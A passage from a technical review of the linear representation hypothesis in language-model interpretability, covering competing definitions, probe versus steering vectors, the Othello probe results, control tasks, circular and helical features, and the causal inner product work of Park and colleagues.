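Lee and colleagues object mainly to the weak form, which says only that some features are linear. One good example proves it, and no number of nonlinear features can disprove it, because a defender can always reply that those weren't among the "some." The weak form is therefore more an established fact than a hypothesis, and little follows from it. Finding a direction for French in one model is no evidence that the same model has a direction for sarcasm, and next year's model may not have a direction for French. Lee and colleagues contrast these changing models with physics, where the universe stays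 the same while researchers test a theory.

Smith conceded part of this in the discussion thread *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?* under his post. He said that by "well supported" he had meant roughly that one can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions. He accepted that going from that to "some or many features" was a bit of a leap.

According to Lee and colleagues, most of the literature implicitly uses the weak form. They found 612 papers containing the phrase on Google Scholar by December 2025, although a few early ones are about unrelated subjects such as how people picture numbers. Among the papers they sorted by use, the most common use was to justify a linear method. For example, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing activations, calls the hypothesis the theoretical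 basis of the field and words it to cover features that are "linear or near-linear". Lee and colleagues object that papers often justify a method with results about another layer or an unrelated feature, so the choice can look well founded when it isn't.

### The case for a loose hypothesis

The hypothesis can be useful before anyone knows how to refute it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls it "remarkably useful" for understanding language models. In the discussion under his post, Smith explains that Elhage and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect networks to store many features along overlapping directions. This implied that sparse autoencoders should recover interpretable directions, and when researchers tried them, the autoencoders often did. Smith calls this great science, though he is sceptical of the strongest claims drawn from it. A strict definition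 in 2022 might have ruled out features that turned out to be interesting.

This is a good defence of using the hypothesis to decide what to try, but a weaker defence of citing it as a reason to believe the result. In Smith's example, the research was informative because it tested a narrower prediction, which would have failed if the autoencoders had returned directions that nobody could interpret.

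In the discussion, one commenter pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a false strong form from a true one whose features are incomprehensible to people. Replying to another question, Smith said that vague hypotheses are hard to disprove, but that evidence could at least disprove the strong form. He thought the strong form implied that a large enough autoencoder should settle on one true set of features, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. He later wrote that the strong view had been very influential in interpretability, though rarely stated, and had since become much less common.

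### Three formulas for one concept

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings of "linear". All three concern a concept with two opposite values, such as male and female.

In the subspace form, changing the concept always moves the representation along the same line:

h("queen") − h("king") = a·v  and  h("woman") − h("man") = a′·v,

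where a and a′ are positive numbers. The steering argument in the opening section used a stricter version, in which the two numbers are equal.

In the measurement form, a linear formula gives the probability p that the concept is present:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b.

For example, p could be the probability that a text is in French. This requires more than a probe that classifies each text correctly, because the probabilities must also be right.

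In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. After "He is the", the model might predict "king", and with the vector added it should predict "queen". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates the formal version as two conditions. For every activation h and every α > 0,

P(concept | h + αv) > P(concept | h),

P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h) for every attribute z that can vary independently of the concept.

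Adding the female vector must therefore raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability that the next word is French rather than English. A single prompt on which that probability changes is enough to refute the claim. The equality allows no error, so a real model will almost certainly violate it by a small amount.

Park and colleagues remark that it is unclear how the three forms relate or which is right, and they prove a connection between them at a model's last layer under further assumptions. Without such assumptions, one form can hold while another fails. Suppose an activation is a single number, four English sentences have activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each French translation is exactly 1 higher. The difference is constant, but an activation of 2 can belong to either language, so no probe can separate the two languages. Now suppose that activations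 have two entries, that two English sentences lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and that their translations lie at (1, 5) and (1, −5). The first entry separates the languages perfectly, but the differences are (1, 5) and (1, −6), which point in very different directions.

Other papers state variants of the hypothesis. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) examines the claim that *all* information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. A successful probe does not establish this, because the rest of the activation may contain the same information. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them out linearly. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal version to concepts with no natural opposite, such as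 whether a text is about an animal.

### A definition that an experiment can refute

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that applies to one feature at a time. The researcher must first fix the model, the layer, the input distribution D, the correct label y(x) for each input x, a loss that measures prediction error, and a tolerance ε. The definition then separates two claims.

The claim about formation is that the layer contains the feature in linear form. It holds if there are weights W and a constant b such that

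the average over D of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

The opening section's example of separating French from English news sentences at layer 15 with at most 1% error has this form. The claim about use is that the rest of the model relies on this representation. It holds if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output, such as a continuation in French.

Changing one of these choices can greatly change the results. GloVe, an older method that assigns a vector to each word, reportedly solved 75% of the word analogies in one set of tests but fewer than 30% in a larger set. Lee and colleagues also describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. If we tolerate 5% error, the formation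 claim is false for "black" but true for "mine" in the same network.

The tolerance also makes the definition more demanding than a typical significance test. Some studies test whether a linear probe does better than chance. With enough examples, a probe that is right 52% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no feature would pass this test, although it is nearly useless. Lee and colleagues add that rejecting a particular model of random activations does not show that the real activations have linear structure.

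The definition can still be met trivially. If D contains only 1,000 sentences and the activations have 4,000 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. D therefore has to be a broad population, and researchers have to estimate the error on sentences they did not use to fit the probe. The claim about use is also less exact than the claim about formation because it has no tolerance, so one researcher might accept steering that works on 60% of prompts while another might require 95%. A second tolerance would fix this.

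A precise test can also fail for reasons unrelated to directions. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into entries that include the one for that concept. He tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The recovery rate within the top 20 entries never exceeded 0.4%, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The prediction clearly failed, but it also assumes that the autoencoder has a correct entry for each concept. If it doesn't, the steering vectors may still encode the concepts.

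### Why a probe vector is not a steering vector

A probe vector and a steering vector for the same layer have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them directly or use one in place of the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that they are different kinds of mathematical object, a difference that becomes visible when the coordinates change.

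The coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of multiplying word vectors by an invertible matrix and applying its inverse to the weights that act on them. The vectors change, but the network's outputs stay the same. Xiong describes the same freedom at the last layer of a language model, where the output probabilities depend only on the dot products of the activation with a vector for each possible next word.

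Suppose each activation h becomes Ah. A steering vector v that is the difference between two activations becomes Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. A probe vector w has to change so that the readings stay the same, which means that the new weights w′ must satisfy

w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h.

This requires w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Take the matrix that doubles the first entry and leaves the second alone:

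A = [2 0; 0 1],  A⁻ᵀ = [½ 0; 0 1].

If both vectors start as (1, 1), then

v = (1, 1) becomes Av = (2, 1),

w = (1, 1) becomes A⁻ᵀw = (½, 1).

The two lists were identical and now differ. The probe's reading of the steering vector, w·v, was 2 in the old coordinates and is still ½·2 + 1·1 = 2 in the new ones. But the cosine between the probe and the steering vector, which is w·v divided by the product of their lengths, has fallen from 1 to 2/(√5·√1.25) = 0.8. Cosines between two steering vectors also change. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but in the new coordinates they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6.

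The distinction affects experiments that steer by adding the probe's weights to the activation. In the old coordinates this adds (1, 1). In the new coordinates it adds (½, 1), which corresponds to (¼, 1) in the old ones. Adding the weights therefore has different effects on two networks that compute the same function, while adding the difference vector v has the same effect on both.

No recipe that uses only the probe vector can produce a nonzero steering vector in a way that works for every change of coordinates. Consider the probe w = (1, 0), which reads only the first entry of h. Replacing the second entry with a·h₁ + b·h₂, for any a and any nonzero b, leaves this probe unchanged, so the recipe must return the same steering vector before and after. That steering vector must therefore also be unchanged by every such replacement, and only the zero vector is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis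 Needs a Group Action* proves this for any number of dimensions above one.

The conversion needs an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. If a linear function can detect French from the activation, one can still do so after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Cosines, however, are generally preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and lengths, including the strength of a steering vector, change even under rescaling. So anyone who reports that the directions for French and for formality are perpendicular needs to justify the inner product they used. Park and colleagues make this choice explicit by defining an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

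The paper finds the problem in practical work on attention, the part of a language model that compares vectors called queries and keys. In the standard version, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the matching inverse leaves the model's outputs unchanged but can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a memory-saving method, uses those cosines to decide which keys to discard. It may work well, but it can discard different keys in two networks that compute the same function, so the cosines cannot be a property of the function.

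One could object that the angles inside a trained network are facts about that particular network. The paper accepts this, but says that researchers must show the angles remain stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. An engineer who monitors a single deployed model may not need the more general claim.

### Which forms are precise enough

A precise hypothesis lets people test it, derive results from it, and tell whether two studies claim the same thing. The 2022 statement and the weak form allow none of this for a particular feature. If the strong form were true, every theorem about linear features would apply to every feature in the network, but testing it requires agreement on what the features are.

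The exact formulas of Park and colleagues are much better starting points for proofs, as the steering result in the opening section showed, but real networks satisfy them only approximately. The definition by Lee and colleagues allows for error, so it can be true of a real network and experiments can test it, but it implies less. If the formation claim holds with 1% error on news sentences, then some probe has 1% error on those sentences, but it may do worse on legal documents. The claim also implies nothing about steering or about what remains after someone removes a direction.

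The information claim also makes studies easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on the coordinates. If h becomes Ah, replacing W with WA⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same, so the claim is true in both versions of the network or in neither. The usual fitting procedure can still give different probes, since it often penalises large weights, and the size of a weight depends on the coordinates. Whether the claim about use depends on the coordinates is determined by how the researcher specifies the intervention. Adding the average difference between French and English activations is the same intervention in any coordinates, but adding five times the unit vector along the probe's weights can be a different intervention when the coordinates change.

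## How well the hypothesis holds in trained networks

The Othello network fails the formation test for one set of labels and passes it for another. The same experiments also tested whether the network uses the feature.

### The Othello probes

Othello is a board game played with black and white discs. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a small language model trained to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Its training data included neither the rules nor the state of the board. The researchers tested whether its activations still tracked the board by fitting probes to label each square black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this accurately, but linear probes did poorly.

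Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested a probe on the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours". With these labels, a disc's label changes every turn even if its colour doesn't. The new labels raised accuracy from at most 75% to over 99%, and the new probe already classified 90.9% of squares correctly in the earliest activations they tested. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures for the new labels.

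The colour probe scored 62.2% on the earliest activations, barely better than the 61.8% obtained without the network by always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game. A linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, so that baseline is easier to beat.

A little algebra shows why colour could defeat a linear probe here. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m·t = 1. Suppose the activation stores m and t along two directions. A linear probe then computes am + bt + c, and it must satisfy

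a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0 (black discs),

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0 (white discs).

Adding the first pair gives c > 0 and adding the second gives c < 0, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can combine m and t. The 2022 result was therefore correct for the labels it used.

The new labels led to a new prediction, which matters because relabelling after every failure would make the loose hypothesis impossible to refute. If the network uses "mine" and "yours", adding the probe's vector for one square should change which moves it treats as legal. Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position with no edit and 0.10 with the added vector. The older, more complicated editing method, which worked through the nonlinear probe, averaged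 0.12.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that even this small network has more than one way of working out its moves, because late in the game the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the first one with a complete board. Editing the board late in the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in its own training rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "sofa" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated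 to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

They called the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags the probe's selectivity:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0.
- Probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost anything. We learn more about the network from a probe with less capacity to memorise, which is a reason to prefer linear probes whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true. Linearity is only a partial safeguard, however, because the linear probe still reached 71.2% accuracy on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang also raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity to 16.6 by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

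Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Perhaps the first layer's accuracy is higher simply because it makes words easier to identify, and most words usually have the same tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The task may therefore be fairly trivial and unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which also penalises a probe that has to memorise.

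Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design them around the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, with an average difference in area under the ROC curve of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

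### Circles

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists findings of linear representations for a wide range of features, including sentiment, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists six papers with counterexamples, some of which challenge more of the hypothesis than others.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Almost anything can occupy two dimensions, so they counted only irreducible features, meaning those that no rotation or shift of the coordinates can split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A place's position could fail this test, because its latitude and longitude may vary independently. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder entries that point in similar directions and examined the part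 of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 month questions, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. In both models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

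The circle refutes the claim that every feature has a single direction. In this case no network could have satisfied it. Suppose one vector v always moved an activation to the next day:

h(Tuesday) = h(Monday) + v, …, h(Monday) = h(Sunday) + v.

Seven steps of v return to the starting day, so 7v = 0, which means v is zero and all seven days have the same activation. The subspace form allows steps of different positive lengths along v, but positive steps in one direction still never return to the start.

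A two-dimensional linear subspace contains the circle, as Engels and colleagues point out, and a linear probe can easily identify a particular day. If the days are numbered 0 to 6 and day j is at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), a probe for day k can use that day's position as its weights. Its output is cos(2π(j − k)/7), which is 1 for day k and at most about 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 makes no mistakes. The days of the week can therefore pass the formation test of Lee and colleagues perfectly even though "one day later" has no steering vector.

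If the hypothesis allows subspaces of any dimension instead of only directions, it excludes nothing, because the whole activation space is itself a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues limit their version to irreducible features with few dimensions, in subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to each other. They say it remains unclear whether their version is the best description of what models do, and they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

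Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions this interpretation. It reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early phrases, changed it by one to two hours.

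The hour has a roughly straight axis, almost perpendicular to the circle, as expected from the original sum of directions. The days look like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary web text for sentences whose activations fill the gaps between days and found no systematic examples. They caution that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. Their result removes one reason for treating the circle as a single feature. A defender of the narrow hypothesis could now describe it as seven features, each with its own direction, that never occur together. This description works, but it leaves out the calendar order of the days.

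### Onions and helices

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in gated recurrent units, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps updating a single activation. They found that these networks stored an item's place in the sequence in onion-like layers, where items in different places shared the same directions but differed in magnitude.

A toy version with a one-number activation shows the difficulty. Let the first and second items, b₁ and b₂, each be +1 or −1, and let the network store

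h = b₁ + ½b₂.

The four possible sequences give h = 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A threshold at zero recovers b₁. But b₂ is +1 at 1.5, −1 at 0.5, +1 at −0.5 and −1 at −1.5, so no single threshold recovers it. A decoder has to recover b₁ first and subtract it from h.

The onion representation is also a counterexample to the multi-dimensional version of the strong form, at least if "every feature" is taken literally, because the second item has no subspace separate from the first. The toy formula still satisfies the 2022 equation, since it is a sum of one fixed vector per item, but a linear probe fails to read that sum. The known example comes from recurrent networks and doesn't establish that today's language models use the same encoding.

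Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a helix in the way GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition problems. In its simplest form, a helix places the number n at

(cn, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where c sets how steeply it climbs and T is how far one counts before completing a turn. With T = 10, the position around the circle depends only on the last digit. This refutes the one-direction version again, since the step from n to n + 1 keeps turning. But three dimensions hold the whole curve, and further circles with other periods would add two dimensions each. The first coordinate is even an ordinary direction for size. Unlike the days of the week, numbers don't wrap around, so nothing forced these models away from a straight line. The circular part must come from something about the task or the training.

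### Frequent facts and rare ones

Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked when linear structure appears at all. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to Paris, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and tested whether one linear formula per relation could turn the activation for the subject into the activation for the object:

h(object) = W·h(subject) + b.

This is a looser sense of "linear" than a fixed vector between the two, because the matrix W can also rotate and stretch. Lee and colleagues report that such a formula tends to work when subject and object often appear together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, and tends to fail when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives.

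Earlier work on the same two relations found that models learned both well, though only country–capital fitted a linear formula, so the difference is probably not due to models failing to learn the rarer facts. The link with frequency is a correlation, and something else about common facts might be responsible. If the link holds more widely, it is a problem for safety work, where the features of most interest may be rare in the training data. A probe that works on capitals would then be poor evidence that a probe will work on an unusual kind of deception.

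### Why training might produce directions

There are theoretical reasons to expect some linearity. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. Each possible next word y has a vector u(y), and the model computes the word's probability from the dot product h·u(y) by a formula called softmax. Under softmax, the log-odds of two words depend only on the difference between their vectors:

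log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

Now suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". Then

h·[(u(queen) − u(king)) − (u(woman) − u(man))] = 0

for the activation h of every such context. The two differences must therefore agree in every direction those activations span. They can still disagree in other directions, which the argument can't reach. The assumption about equal odds holds if concepts are independent of each other, but real text is less tidy. If books mention kings three times as often as queens and mention men and women equally, the two log-odds differ and the argument fails.

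Jiang and colleagues' second argument covers contexts that determine the gender, and relies on how training works. It uses one activation for feminine contexts and another for masculine ones. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, keeps falling as the wrong word's probability approaches zero, so training makes the difference u(queen) − u(king) grow without limit. The direction of this difference converges to the one that separates the two activations by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two activations, so the direction of u(woman) − u(man) converges to it too. They prove this for a simplified loss with the activations held fixed, and the alignment becomes perfect only in the limit of infinite training.

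Real networks seldom get there. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, followed the alignment during training, in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their data has two concepts, shape and colour, and they measure the cosine between the square-minus-circle difference for red objects and the same difference for blue ones. A cosine of 1 means that shape has one direction whatever the colour. What spoils it is any part of the data that depends on the combination of shape and colour, which has the same form as the product m·t in Othello. Let r₁ be the strength of that part relative to the part that depends on shape alone, measured in the inputs, and let r₂ be the same ratio in the outputs the network must learn. In a two-layer linear network, the cosine ends at

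(1 − √(r₁r₂)) / (1 + √(r₁r₂)).

If either ratio is zero, shape ends up with a single direction. If both are ¼, the cosine is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

The result matters because alignment determines how well probes transfer. Yang and colleagues show that a shape probe fitted only on red objects misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about Φ(−k·cosine), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how well separated the blue shapes are. With k = 2, a cosine of 1 gives 2.3% errors and a cosine of 0.6 gives 11.5%. So a feature can have a good probe in each context but no single probe direction that works equally well in both.

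The exact solution assumes a symmetrical dataset and a final layer that is always at its optimum. Yang and colleagues also extend the theory to deeper and nonlinear networks. They prove that the two nonlinear functions they study weaken alignment, so each function's inputs are better aligned than its outputs. They found evidence of this in two current models, DINOv3 and Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities made linear probes generalise better.

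### Theory at the last layer, results in the middle

Jiang and colleagues' argument and Park and colleagues' 2023 theorem both start from the formula that turns the final activation into word probabilities. Neither covers earlier layers, whose activations still undergo nonlinear processing. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually give the clearest linear results in intermediate layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, were most effective at layer 15. Several of the nonlinear codes in their survey, including the number helix, come from the last layer, where theory gives the most reason to expect linear ones.

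Nobody has explained why the peak comes midway through the network. Gupta and colleagues expect early and middle layers to represent the concept itself and late layers to represent the coming prediction. That would fit the pattern, but they don't test it as an explanation. Yang and colleagues find that alignment improves with depth, which alone wouldn't produce a peak in the middle. The theorems apply to the last layer, so a researcher who fits a probe or adds a vector at layer 15 can't yet cite them as a guarantee.

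## When a direction that reads a concept also changes it

Park and colleagues proved that, at a language model's last layer, the direction for reading a concept determines the direction for changing it, provided the concept meets certain conditions.

### From word pairs to a probe

Write λ(x) for the final activation after the text x, and γ(y) for the previous section's u(y), which Park and colleagues call the unembedding vector of the word y. The softmax formula is then

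P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. They specify male⇒female, for example, by listing word pairs that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

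Now assume the subspace form of the hypothesis for the unembedding vectors. Every pair then differs along one direction γ_W, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = a·γ_W for some positive a, which may differ between pairs. Under softmax, the log-odds of the two words are then

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a·λ(x)·γ_W.

So γ_W is also a probe vector. The first equality holds for any two words in any model of this kind, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. The second equality depends on the hypothesis, because the same γ_W has to work for "man" and "woman" and every other pair.

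A probe fitted to labelled text may behave differently. If French text were disproportionately about men, the probe could use signs of French as evidence of maleness. Word pairs don't contain this correlation, so Park and colleagues suggest that γ_W might be viewed as an ideal probe.

### The matching steering vector

Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), regardless of the text. Suppose this change is 2, and the model originally gave "queen" a probability of 0.20 when choosing between the two words. The original odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. Steering multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives odds of 1.85 and a probability of about 0.65.

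The obvious choice for v is the probe vector itself, but it usually changes other concepts too. Take a model with two-entry activations and four words:

king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1), reine (2, 1).

The gender direction is γ_W = (1, 0) in both languages, and the language direction is γ_Z = (1, 1). Suppose the model gives feminine words a total probability of 20% and French words 10%. Adding (2, 0), a multiple of the probe vector, raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 2. The probability of French words rises from 10% to 45%. Adding (2, −2) also raises the gender log-odds by 2, but leaves the language log-odds unchanged, since 2 − 2 = 0. The probability of feminine words rises to 65%, and the probability of French words stays at 10%.

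A good steering vector therefore has to satisfy

v·γ_W > 0, and v·γ_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z.

Park and colleagues show that these conditions also hold for the difference between the activations of two texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that differ only in the odds of one concept. Steering with a vector that meets them does not change the odds of any separable concept, at any strength.

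The conditions determine one direction only if there are enough separable concepts. If activations have d entries, the proof requires d − 1 such concepts whose directions, together with γ_W, span the whole space. Activations in LLaMA-2 7B, the model Park and colleagues tested, have 4,096 entries, so the proof would require 4,095 concepts separable from gender, which is more than anyone has listed.

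### An inner product from the vocabulary

In the example, the gender and language directions have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, although the concepts are separable. The cosine depends on the choice of coordinates, which the training objective doesn't determine because it depends only on the word probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that the probe vector alone doesn't determine the steering vector.

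Park and colleagues supply the missing information by requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular. They define a causal inner product as a rule γ·Mγ′, with M a symmetric positive definite matrix, such that

γ_W·Mγ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable.

The vector v = Mγ_W links reading to steering. The definition gives v·γ_Z = 0, and v·γ_W is positive because M is positive definite, so v satisfies both conditions for a steering vector.

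To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues make a further assumption. If we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it is feminine. The assumption concerns a list of words, not running text, where the two might well be correlated. Given enough separable concepts, it implies that the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is a causal inner product. For the four words above,

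Cov(γ) = ¼ [2 1; 1 1],  Cov(γ)⁻¹ = 4 [1 −1; −1 2],  Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W = (4, −4).

This points in the same direction as (2, −2), and the calculation never used γ_Z. It works because the vocabulary contains every combination of gender and language. If "reine" were missing, the same calculation would give a multiple of (2, −1), which adds 1 to the log-odds of French for every 2 it adds to the log-odds of a feminine word.

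The recipe gives equivalent results in any coordinates, since the covariance changes along with the vectors. However, the assumptions don't determine d of the constants in M, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1. For the concepts used in the proof, this choice affects the length of the steering vector but not its direction.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb tense, plurals, capitalisation, gender, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. Each word had to be a single token (an item in the model's vocabulary), which ruled out "princess". The number of usable pairs per concept ranged from 4 to 63. They left out one pair at a time, estimated the concept's direction from the others, and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, real pairs aligned with the direction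 much better than random pairs of words. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated causal inner product. Directions for related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The capitalisation direction overlapped with those for several language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns. The ordinary inner product showed the same pattern less clearly in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B it did not reflect meaning at all.

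Park et al. tested reading on French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated the two sets, while the gender direction did not. To test steering, they added multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the final activation for 15 sentence openings. The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", the largest multiple made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

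The Wikipedia test is informative because the passages played no part in finding the direction. The steering test adds less than it appears to. Adding α·Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W changes the log-odds of two words y₁ and y₀ by

α·γ_W·Cov(γ)⁻¹(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)),

which is α times the same inner product that the word-pair experiment measured. Once the pairs align and the concepts are perpendicular, steering at the last layer has to work. The rankings across the whole vocabulary are the only part that the earlier measurements don't already settle.

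### Hierarchies, and perpendicular nonsense

Some concepts have no opposite. There is no word for a non-animal that pairs with "dog" as "queen" pairs with "king". In their 2025 paper, Park and colleagues therefore represent "is an animal" as a vector ℓ with a definite length as well as a direction. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish becomes a polytope, in this case a triangle. For a narrower concept inside a broader one, the theory predicts

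ℓ(animal)·(ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0,

so moving from "animal" to "mammal" adds detail without making the word any more or less an animal. They tested the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

Golechha and colleagues object, in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, that perpendicular directions are what anyone should expect in such a large space. The cosine between two random vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for the 2,048 entries of Gemma-2B. The change of coordinates behind the causal inner product, called whitening, pushes word vectors still closer to perpendicular. In a model with six words and six dimensions, it can make all six exactly perpendicular. Group the words a, b and c under a made-up category, and the category's vector a + b + c is perpendicular to the difference between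 two of its members, because

(a + b + c)·(a − b) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on concepts that should have broken the pattern. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to be opposed. Categories made of unrelated objects showed the same geometry as animals. Real categories also showed this geometry when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, so the finding fails a random-network control.

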